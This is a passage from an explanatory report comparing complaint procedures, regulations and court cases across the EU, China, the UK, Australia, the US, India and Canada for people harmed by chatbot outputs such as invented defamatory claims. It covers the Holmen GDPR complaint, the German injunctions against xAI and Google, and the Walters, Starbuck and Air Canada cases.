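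Anthropic's contact options for EU users have become worse. Its contact page used to offer a chat tool or an email address, but now offers only the chat tool, with no indication of whether a person can join the conversation. Inflection AI still provides an email address as well as the help function in its app. Providing an email address is an easy way to meet the requirement, as long as someone reads the messages.

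Article 12 offers limited protection even when a company complies with it. It covers only users, so Jane Doe couldn't rely on it to discuss a stranger's account. It also guarantees users a way to contact the company but not a decision on their complaint. The support agent Allan Brooks eventually reached at OpenAI apparently couldn't do much for him.

### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the companies that make and use AI systems, so its complaint rights don't depend on whether a chatbot hosts anything, though they are limited in other ways.

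Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products comply with it. The complainant doesn't need to have an account or to have personally suffered a loss. Doe, the man who used ChatGPT, or a charity acting on its own initiative could each complain about it.

A breach is hard to find because the Act has no general ban on false or defamatory answers. It does prohibit some harmful practices, which OpenAI's *EU AI Act* lists for its customers. These include manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and exploiting vulnerabilities linked to age or disability in a similarly harmful way. A parent might base a complaint on the second prohibition if a chatbot pushed a child towards self-harm. Holmen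 would have trouble showing that an invented story about murder fell under either one.

An authority that receives a complaint must take it into account in its supervision, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling, a correction or compensation. Complaints to the DSA regulator are similar in this respect. In both cases, one person's evidence may start an investigation that eventually protects others.

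Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness.

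Suppose an employer used an AI system to screen applicants and rejected Holmen because the system's output described him as a murderer. Under Article 86, he could ask the employer to explain the decision, and he might learn about the false story that way. The explanation wouldn't by itself get him the job or correct the system. He couldn't use Article 86 to ask OpenAI why ChatGPT had generated the same story when he used it at home, because nobody had made a decision about him in that case.

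The Act's original timetable made both articles applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would leave Article 86 with little to apply to in the meantime, because it covers only systems that count as high-risk. Article 85 doesn't have that condition, so people can already use it for breaches of the rules in force.

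Copyright holders can complain more directly to the companies. Under the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, signatories agree to name a contact for rightsholders, accept their complaints electronically and deal with them within a reasonable time. They also agree to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, so a complaint can concern outputs as well as training data.

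OpenAI has a web form for complaints that it has not followed the copyright chapter. A novelist who finds long passages of her book in ChatGPT's answers can use it. OpenAI says it will acknowledge and review her complaint, though it doesn't promise to acknowledge ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It gives no deadline on the page and doesn't say there that it will tell her the result.

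## What do laws outside the EU require?

Chinese law comes closest to giving someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen a right to complain about a chatbot's answer. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must accept complaints from anyone, publish its time limits for handling them and tell people the result. When it finds illegal output, it must also correct the fault, and the rules list further training of the model as one way to do this.

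Britain, Australia and India wrote their complaint duties mainly for material that people share online, so applying them to private chats raises much the same problems as under the EU's Digital Services Act. The United States has no general complaint duty, only narrower laws on subjects such as intimate images and companion chatbots.

### China's 2023 rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response time limits, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. Providers choose the time limits themselves. The article covers complaints from the public, so people wouldn't need an account to complain.

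The Measures also make it unnecessary to settle who wrote the answer, because Article 9 gives the provider the legal responsibilities of a producer of online content. A company therefore could not reject Holmen's complaint on the ground that it merely stores what users supply. Article 4 forbids infringing other people's reputation, so an invented murder story could well count as illegal content.

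Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through "model optimisation training and other measures", and report to the authorities. The provider may not have to retrain its model, because the Chinese text follows the mention of training with the character 等, meaning "and so on", which could make training only an example. But the article lists correction separately from stopping the output, which suggests that a filter on Holmen's name would not always be enough.

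An earlier, stricter draft required providers to prevent a repeat within three months, through training or similar methods, whenever users reported output that broke the rules, according to AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The final version omits the deadline and any mention of users' reports in this context, though a company that reads a valid complaint has presumably discovered the content.

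Retraining couldn't guarantee a permanent fix, but without a deadline a complainant can't say by what date the company should have fixed the model.

The same procedure also serves political censorship. Article 4 bans output that incites subversion or damages the country's image, as well as output that harms someone's reputation. Article 14 treats all illegal content alike and requires companies to report users who break the law with a chatbot. Someone whose chat touches on a forbidden subject may therefore have good reason not to submit it with a complaint about something else.

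### Practice in China

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, companies should take complaints by telephone, email, text message or a window in the product, and set a time limit for handling them. They should also employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. The staff's duties include analysing complaints from outsiders. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, the company should fine-tune the model.

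Allan Brooks's emails to OpenAI might have gone further under such a system. The standard also covers refusals. A chatbot should decline questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others. A nurse whose question was blocked could cite this rule, but would have no right to a ruling.

The standard is less demanding about the answers themselves. It requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's raw output to be free of 31 listed risks, including damage to someone's reputation. As a "GB/T" standard, it is formally a recommendation, but companies have a reason to follow it because it supports the official registration of AI services. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies replace their models quickly.

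Alibaba applies the complaint duty in the March 2025 user agreement for its chatbot Tongyi, *通义用户服务协议*. The agreement invites complaints about generated content that violates someone's rights, including reputation, likeness and personal information. Users can complain through the app's settings, and anyone can complain by email. This suits Holmen's problem much better than OpenAI's list of measures against users. But the agreement promises only "timely" handling, with no number of days, although Article 15 requires published time limits. Alibaba may publish them elsewhere.

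In the March 2026 English version of its *Terms of Use*, DeepSeek offers a contact button and an email address for complaints about false or illegal information. It doesn't promise a reply or a deadline, and it reserves the right to use the feedback without paying for it. These English terms are weak evidence of what the company tells people in China.

People in China can also complain to the Cyberspace Administration, which opened a reporting channel for 14 types of AI violation in June 2026 (MLex, *Chinese regulator launches reporting portal for AI-linked violations*, 2026). GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026) lists false information, impersonation, violations of children's rights and failure to register a model among them, and gives a hotline number and a website. In its notice, the regulator asks the public to help supervise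 the industry but doesn't offer complainants a decision or compensation.

On 6 July the regulator announced enforcement results involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). It had announced the investigation in April, so the June channel can't have prompted it. There is no sign that individual complaints did either.

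### China's rules on companion chatbots

Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Article 21 of these rules requires a convenient way to submit appeals, complaints and reports, with clear procedures and time limits, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 15 of the 2023 Measures mentions complaints and reports but not appeals.

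The rules also require providers to let users copy their chat history. A user whose companion chatbot encouraged self-harm could therefore attach the conversation to a complaint as evidence, but a relative without access to the account could not. If a provider detects that a user intends suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, even if no one has complained.

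The provider of a companion service must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the provider handles complaints, so a regulator can look at the whole system even if it never rules on one person's case.

The rules exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as question-answering, work assistants and education, so the man with bromism would have had to rely on the 2023 Measures. Allan Brooks's case would be harder to classify, because his conversations began with mathematics and became much closer to a relationship.

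Where no other law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000). The top half of that range applies only when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. A large company could easily pay such a fine, so the regulators' power to stop the service probably matters more.

Alibaba and ByteDance announced that they would remove custom characters from their chatbots on the day the rules took effect, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds Yuanbao to the list. The complaint duty is unlikely to have been the main reason for these removals, since the rules also require age checks and parental controls and ban virtual partners for minors, all of which cost more than a complaints desk.

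### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it regulates to let people report illegal content easily. Services that children are likely to use must do the same for content harmful to children. Each service must also have a complaints procedure that is easy to use and leads to "appropriate action". Users can also complain about a ban or the removal of their content.

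The Act's duties extend to an "affected person" in the UK who doesn't use the service, such as the subject of the content or the parent of a child user. Doe would count as the subject of the content if the reports about her had been on a regulated service.

Ofcom, the regulator, explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act applies when people can share a chatbot's output with other users, when they can publish their own chatbots, or when the chatbot searches several websites or databases. Services that generate pornography have separate duties. A chatbot that only talks to its user and doesn't search the web can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties still wouldn't cover harmful answers that are legal, as bad advice about salt generally is.

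OpenAI's procedure for Britain sets a target time for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints, which its general guidance does not. The company aims to finish within ten business days, or longer for complex reports, according to OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*. But it will follow up "only if we need more information or have additional information to share".

The British target didn't cover the reports sent from Mimi's account in Dublin, and OpenAI could have met it while leaving 19 of the 20 reports unanswered.

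OpenAI also has a form for complaints that it is breaking the UK's Online Safety Act. It addresses the form to "a UK user", although the Act also lets affected persons make such complaints. Ofcom uses complaints to spot problems with companies but doesn't settle individual disputes.

Holmen would do better under British data protection law. Since 19 June 2026, section 164A of the Data Protection Act 2018 has required organisations to acknowledge a complaint about someone's personal data within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. The duty doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a search engine or has other users. It should cover a false statement about a named person, but not dangerous medical advice.

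If the company rejects the complaint, the person can take it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In response to an information request, the ICO said it held no internal guidance in force since August 2025 on data protection complaints about AI or chatbots (*IC-511312-J7Y3*, 2026). Its staff can still apply their general procedures, but those don't cover what to do when a company says it can't reproduce a chatbot's answer.

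### Australia

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can get individual items taken down. It accepts complaints about the bullying of children, serious online abuse of adults, intimate images and illegal material. For bullying or adult abuse, the person must first complain to the service. If the material is still up after 48 hours, eSafety can order the service to remove it, normally within 24 hours. Victims of intimate-image abuse can go straight to eSafety.

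This would help a teenager whose classmate has posted a chatbot-made nude, but it would do little for Holmen. Abuse of an adult counts only if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that someone probably intended serious harm, and nobody intended ChatGPT's story about him. Doe's case is stronger because her former boyfriend sent his reports to people she knew.

OpenAI's written commitments to Australians are slightly better than those it makes to Britons. It promises to acknowledge reports that it is breaking Australia's Online Safety Act and aims to review them within ten business days, according to OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act*, but it doesn't promise to tell people the outcome. It also tells people they can take concerns about its compliance directly to eSafety, and gives them the link.

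Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 cover companion chatbots. They mainly require companies to keep children away from sexual, violent and self-harm material, with age checks where the risk is high. A parent who finds that a companion has discussed self-harm with a 12-year-old can report a possible breach to eSafety. The report could lead to better safeguards for other children, but the codes don't provide compensation for the child affected.

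### The United States

The US federal Take It Down Act sets the firmest deadline. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law applies to realistic AI-made fakes too. The person depicted doesn't need an account but has to sign the request, give enough information to locate the image and say in good faith that they didn't consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platforms' duties.

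The law's definition of a platform limits this duty. It covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' material and those that regularly publish or host intimate images without consent. X is clearly such a forum, so the duty applies to fakes that Grok posts there. An ordinary chatbot in a private conversation probably isn't one. Someone whose classmate made a fake picture of them could get it removed from a social network, but the law wouldn't make the chatbot company stop generating new ones. Identical copies are also easier to find than a second fake that differs by a few pixels.

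California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, relies on lawsuits rather than a complaints process. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and maintain a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

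People other than users can also sue, so a bereaved parent may be able to bring a claim. But the operator must have broken one of the law's specific duties, and a false or dangerous answer isn't automatically a breach. The law doesn't require operators to accept complaints or reply to them, so it doesn't help people who want a correction without hiring a lawyer.

### India

India has the most complete complaints procedure, if it applies to chatbots. Under the Information Technology Rules of 2021, an online intermediary must publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer, who has to acknowledge complaints within 24 hours. Amendments in February 2026 cut the general deadline for resolving complaints from 15 days to seven, and the deadline for removing intimate images from 24 hours to two. The rules let "a user or a victim" complain. Anyone dissatisfied with the officer's decision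 can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee, whose orders bind the company.

As in Europe, a chatbot company can object that its model wrote the answer. The 2026 amendments impose duties on intermediaries whose tools generate pictures, audio or video, which weakens the objection for that material but not for plain text. A person shown in a fake nude therefore has a better case than a person falsely called a murderer in a text answer.

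Government control of the appeals committee is also risky because the committee can order companies to remove posts as well as restore them, and the government may have an interest in the result.

### The duties compared

The table shows what the laws require of the services they cover. The last column concerns changes to the model itself, not filters or the removal of a single item.

| Law | Must there be a channel? | Deadline | Reply to the complainant? | Outside appeal? | Change to the model? |
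|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 Measures | Yes, for the public | The company sets and publishes one | Yes, with the result | Users can complain to the authorities | Correction of illegal output, with training as a named method |
| China, companion rules | Yes, including appeals | The company sets one | Yes | No separate appeal body | Not through Article 21, but the 2023 Measures still apply |
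| UK, Online Safety Act | Yes, for users and affected persons | None in the Act | The Act requires "appropriate action" | Ofcom doesn't decide individual cases | No |
| UK, data protection law | Yes, for people whose data is involved | 30 days to acknowledge | Yes, with the outcome | ICO | Not expressly |
| Australia, Online Safety Act and codes | Depends on the type of service | 24 hours to obey most removal orders | Depends on the code or standard | eSafety, for listed harms | No general duty |
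| US, Take It Down Act | Yes, for intimate images | 48 hours to remove | No | The FTC enforces but doesn't hear appeals | No |
| California, SB 243 | No | None | No | Court | No |
| India, IT Rules | Yes, for users and victims | 24 hours to acknowledge, usually seven days to resolve | Yes | Grievance Appellate Committee, with binding orders | No |

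## What can a regulator or a court do for someone harmed by a chatbot's statement?

A German court can order a company to stop its AI from repeating a false claim, and in one case did so within seven weeks. A data protection authority can order changes to how a chatbot handles someone's data, but this can take much longer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained in March 2025 that ChatGPT had falsely said he murdered two of his sons, and his case was still open in October 2026. American courts can award damages, though the radio host Mark Walters lost his defamation suit against OpenAI after almost two years. A Canadian airline passenger received C$812 for a chatbot's false statement.

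### The right to accurate data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies in Norway. Its accuracy principle, in Article 5(1)(d), requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some situations, such as when an organisation is using their data unlawfully, but it has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

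A request is normally free, and the organisation has a month to answer, or three if the request is complex. That is a firmer deadline than most chatbot companies set for reports of false answers. Someone who is not satisfied can complain to a data protection authority, also for free. The authority can order a correction and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. It can't award compensation, so anyone who wants it has to sue.

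These rights work well for a database. If a bank has the wrong date of birth on file, a clerk can overwrite it. OpenAI could likewise delete the story from Holmen's chat history, but not from the model's weights. Invented stories like this one are new content, not copies of errors in the training data, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, published in October 2026.

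Researchers can adjust a model's weights so that it completes a sentence differently. Checking whether the change worked is easiest for a fact the model states consistently, such as the city where a famous tower stands, and much harder for a guess that may change from one try to the next. The same weights also contribute to many other answers, so an edit can introduce errors elsewhere.

Regulators have differed on whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they don't, and that people's rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that it depends on the model. A company that calls its model anonymous has to show that the chance of getting someone's data out of it is insignificant.

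Jansen raises an even earlier question, whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. That depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. If a user asks for a crime novel with Holmen as the villain, nobody should mistake the result for information about him. But the chatbot's answer to Holmen read like a news summary and included his full name and home town, so it ought to count as personal data.

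### Four possible corrections

| Correction | What it could do for Holmen | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Block his name | Stop ChatGPT from writing anything that names him | True statements disappear too, and a question that describes him without naming him gets past the block |
| Filter the accusation | Stop answers that connect him with murder | The filter may miss a paraphrase or a different invented crime |
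| Search the web before answering | Give the model real pages to work from | The model can misread a page or mix up two people, and may still invent things when it doesn't search |
| Retrain or fine-tune the model | Make it likelier to admit that it doesn't know who he is | It may still invent something, and older copies don't change |

Web search is probably the most useful of these for an ordinary person, because it lets ChatGPT give a correct answer. But news organisations in several countries have named Holmen when reporting that the murder story was false. A chatbot that searches for him should get the facts right, but it will probably still mention child murder.

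### Holmen's complaint

Holmen first wrote to OpenAI, which sent him a "template-answer", according to noyb's complaint of 20 March 2025 to the Norwegian authority. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that this was the privacy group's second complaint against OpenAI. noyb filed the first in Austria in 2024, over a public figure's date of birth. In that case, OpenAI said it could not block the date without blocking everything else about the person.

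In Holmen's case noyb asked the authority to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him
- restrict OpenAI's use of his data while the investigation lasts
- fine the company

It didn't ask for compensation, which the authority couldn't have awarded anyway.

OpenAI could probably satisfy the second request with a name filter. It is less clear what would satisfy the first. Holmen has never had a public role, so the accurate answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" was probably "I don't know." To train the model to give that answer about him, OpenAI might have to use examples containing his name, which means using more of his data. Training it to give that answer about private people in general would help far more people, but noyb's request covers only Holmen.

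OpenAI warns users that its outputs may not accurately reflect real people. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the company can't comply with the accuracy principle. That goes a bit far, since a company can take every reasonable step and still make mistakes. But the warning isn't a defence if OpenAI could reasonably have done more, for example by training ChatGPT not to accuse private people of crimes without a source.

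According to the BBC, OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT. In its complaint, noyb accepted that web search might make a repeat less likely but pointed out that the original conversation was still there.

Both sides also had reason to care which country's authority would decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU establishment in Ireland normally answers to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which noyb accuses of protecting companies "by inaction". noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI makes its real decisions in San Francisco. On LinkedIn, it had found only 22 people at the Dublin office, most in sales or customer roles.

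Jansen reports that the Irish commission is nevertheless now handling the case, but mentions no decision 19 months after noyb filed it. The GDPR sets no deadline for authorities to rule, although a complainant who hears nothing about progress for three months can go to court. On its website, noyb lists 408 of its 890 cases as pending. That suggests a long queue, but without filing dates the figures don't show how long a typical complaint takes.

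### The names ChatGPT wouldn't print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, then stop at the name with an error message. People soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company soon let ChatGPT use the name again.

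ChatGPT had made false claims about at least two of the others. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, according to Search Engine Journal. He had helped to expose the bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT made up about him. OpenAI didn't explain why it blocked each name, but blocking seems to be its response to at least some complaints.

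The block stopped ChatGPT from calling Hood a criminal, but it also stopped it from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower. It caused problems for other people who shared a blocked name, too. A student called David Faber couldn't have ChatGPT check a job application with his name at the top, and a teacher with a Brian Hood in the class couldn't ask it to sort the register.

Blocking a name inconveniences more people when the name is common. A block on "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" would affect very few people, while there are probably thousands of David Mayers. Pranksters could also hide a blocked name in a web page or picture, which could make ChatGPT stop partway through reading it. A block may be a sensible emergency measure for a few days, but leaving it in place doesn't correct the underlying error.

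### Injunctions in Germany

Companies and associations can't use the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. In Germany they can use civil law instead, and three of them have won injunctions in two cases against the operators of AI systems.

In the first case, Grok's account on the social network X wrote on 6 August 2025 that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the German federal government. On 23 September LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court in Hamburg, banned xAI from repeating the claim. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

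The court reasoned that readers would take the post as a statement of fact, particularly since Grok describes its answers as fact-based. xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on the account, so it was responsible for them even though an AI wrote them. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true. It was given a chance to respond on this point but offered nothing, which made the case easier than most. The court didn't hold a hearing, partly because the post was still online.

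Google contested a case in Munich more strongly. The case concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with search results. On 20 January 2026, a search for the book and magazine shop Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview said the shop lured customers into subscription traps and linked it to two other companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search.

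The shop's owner and a related publisher complained by post and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to a web form, so they complained again through the form. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations. According to the Munich regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time the court ruled, a new overview included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

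Google told the court that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. On 28 May the court rejected this argument and banned most of the accusations. It found that the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source Google listed, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers at all. Google's AI had searched the web and had real pages to work from, but it still mixed up unrelated companies.

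LG München I also rejected the argument that users could follow the links and check for themselves. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the court applied the same rule to an overview that readers can understand on its own. It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Google counted as the overview's author, so it lost the liability protection that the Digital Services Act gives to hosts. The court pointed out that the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites hadn't made the accusations. A chatbot company might lose the same protection for its model's answers.

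Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court's theory of liability is more unusual than the falsehood itself. The theory may not last, because the ruling is an interim injunction and Google has said it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Google maintains that its overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), but the court found that this one did not.

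Part of the court's reasoning also fits search summaries better than ordinary chat. The court thought Google could check an overview against the pages behind it, but when ChatGPT answers from its weights, there may be no page to check. Both German cases were also about text that strangers could see. Holmen saw the murder story in his own private chat, so he might first have to show that ChatGPT was likely to generate it for someone else.

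### Defamation suits in the United States

Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group, and ChatGPT wrongly described it as a case against Walters for fraud and embezzlement. In January 2024 the judge allowed the claim to continue, but on 19 May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

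The defamation claim failed partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him at first that it couldn't open the link, and he had seen warnings that it could be wrong. ABA Journal reports that he found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and that he never published it. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl also knew the lawsuit he was asking about was newer than the information available to that version of ChatGPT.

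This part of the ruling protects OpenAI less than it may seem, because Riehl was a careful reader who had good reasons for doubt. A landlord who looks up a prospective tenant may have no such reasons and may never check.

The judge also found that Walters hadn't shown negligence or actual malice. In American law, actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes things up about people. The judge thought that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

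The remaining reason was that Walters couldn't recover any damages. He had suffered no actual loss, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages. Complaining to the company can therefore help even if it never replies, because a complaint may preserve a claim for damages and makes it harder for the company to argue later that it didn't know about the false statement.

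Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim on the points where Walters failed. In late 2024 it noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had seen on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. The company's attempts to use Google's correction tools were "fruitless", according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

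Wolf River sued Google on 11 March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* lists the case as one of at least six American suits over AI defamation in two years. Wolf River's customers, unlike Riehl, apparently believed what they read, and the company can cite lost contracts. The case was still pending in November 2025.

Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has also sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview falsely identified him as a sex offender and that a concert was cancelled as a result, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the false summary no longer appears. That should keep other promoters from seeing it, but it doesn't compensate him for the lost fee.

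Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, has sued two companies, including Meta. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He had complained to Meta months earlier. According to his lawsuit, the company responded by blocking answers about him, but the accusation resurfaced in the chatbot's voice feature. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly and admitted that the fix hadn't dealt with the underlying problem.

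Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, after little more than three months. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI, and neither side said whether Meta had paid him. This may be a good outcome for Starbuck, but Meta is unlikely to make a similar offer to everyone its chatbot defames. Starbuck has a large online following, and a quick settlement spared Meta a public fight with him.

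The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its AI models Bard, Gemini and Gemma. Google replied that most of the claims concerned old errors in Bard that it had worked to fix, and that a creative user can get a chatbot to say misleading things. On 24 July 2026, Google lost its attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

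The case now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google*). Discovery could show what Google did with Starbuck's complaints, and so whether it knew that its models were still making false claims about him. A judge who lets a case go ahead hasn't decided that the plaintiff is right, and Walters lost after getting past the same stage.

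### A small claim against Air Canada

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

Moffatt complained to Air Canada and included a screenshot. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. Air Canada also offered him a C$200 coupon, which he turned down. He then took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, and represented himself.

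Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. The Munich court took a similar view of Google's links two years later.

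The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. After the ruling, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the website, although it isn't clear that the ruling was the reason.

Moffatt was a paying customer, he had kept a screenshot, and his loss was the difference between two fares. The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide had none of these advantages. He would have to prove what ChatGPT told him and deal with terms that rule out medical use, and his losses might well be too large for a small-claims tribunal. The tribunal's decision in Moffatt's case doesn't bind other courts, though small businesses and their customers may still find it instructive.

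### Deaths and injuries

Lawsuits over deaths and psychological harm have so far led to settlements and procedural rulings but have resolved few legal questions. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and those of several other families on undisclosed terms. A judge has ordered the release of chat logs in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and Jane Doe obtained a temporary block on her alleged stalker's account. In a newer kind of claim, a 60-year-old Dane was suing OpenAI in October 2026 after he reportedly stopped paying his rent on ChatGPT's advice and became homeless, according to Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026). These plaintiffs have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm,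 which is harder than proving that a statement is false, especially when the person was already ill or in distress.

### Cost, time and results

In the German cases, the loser paid most of the legal costs. The Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to pay all of them and valued the dispute at €10,000, which kept the fees low because they rise with the value. In Munich, the two publishers had to pay a fifth of the court costs because they lost on a few points. American plaintiffs usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, unless the lawyers agree to take a share of the proceeds.

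None of the rulings in the table ordered a company to retrain its model. Where the product changed, the company chose how to change it, often before the case was over.

| Route and case | Cost to the complainant | Time | Remedy | Change to the model or product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy complaint, Holmen | No filing fee; noyb represents him | Open after 19 months | None yet | OpenAI added web search before the complaint |
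| German injunction, Campact | xAI bears the costs | 7 weeks from the post | Ban on repeating the claim | Unclear |
| German injunction, Munich publishers | A fifth of the court costs, and part of the lawyers' fees | 4 months from the first search | Ban on most of the claims; Google plans to appeal | New overview text before the ruling |
| US defamation, Walters | Usually own lawyers | 23 months | None; he lost | Unclear |
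| US defamation, Wolf River | Usually own lawyers | Pending after 8 months | None by November 2025 | Unclear |
| US defamation, Starbuck and Meta | Undisclosed | Just over 3 months | Settlement with an advisory role | Meta had blocked answers about him before the suit |
| US defamation, Starbuck and Google | Usually own lawyers | In discovery after 9 months | None by July 2026 | Google says it worked on the Bard errors |
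| Small claim, Moffatt | C$125, which he got back | 15 months from the chat | C$812.02 | Chatbot gone from the website, reason unclear |
| Wrongful death, Garcia | Undisclosed | 15 months to the settlement | Undisclosed settlement | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s while the suit was pending |

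## What do user ratings do when they are used in training?

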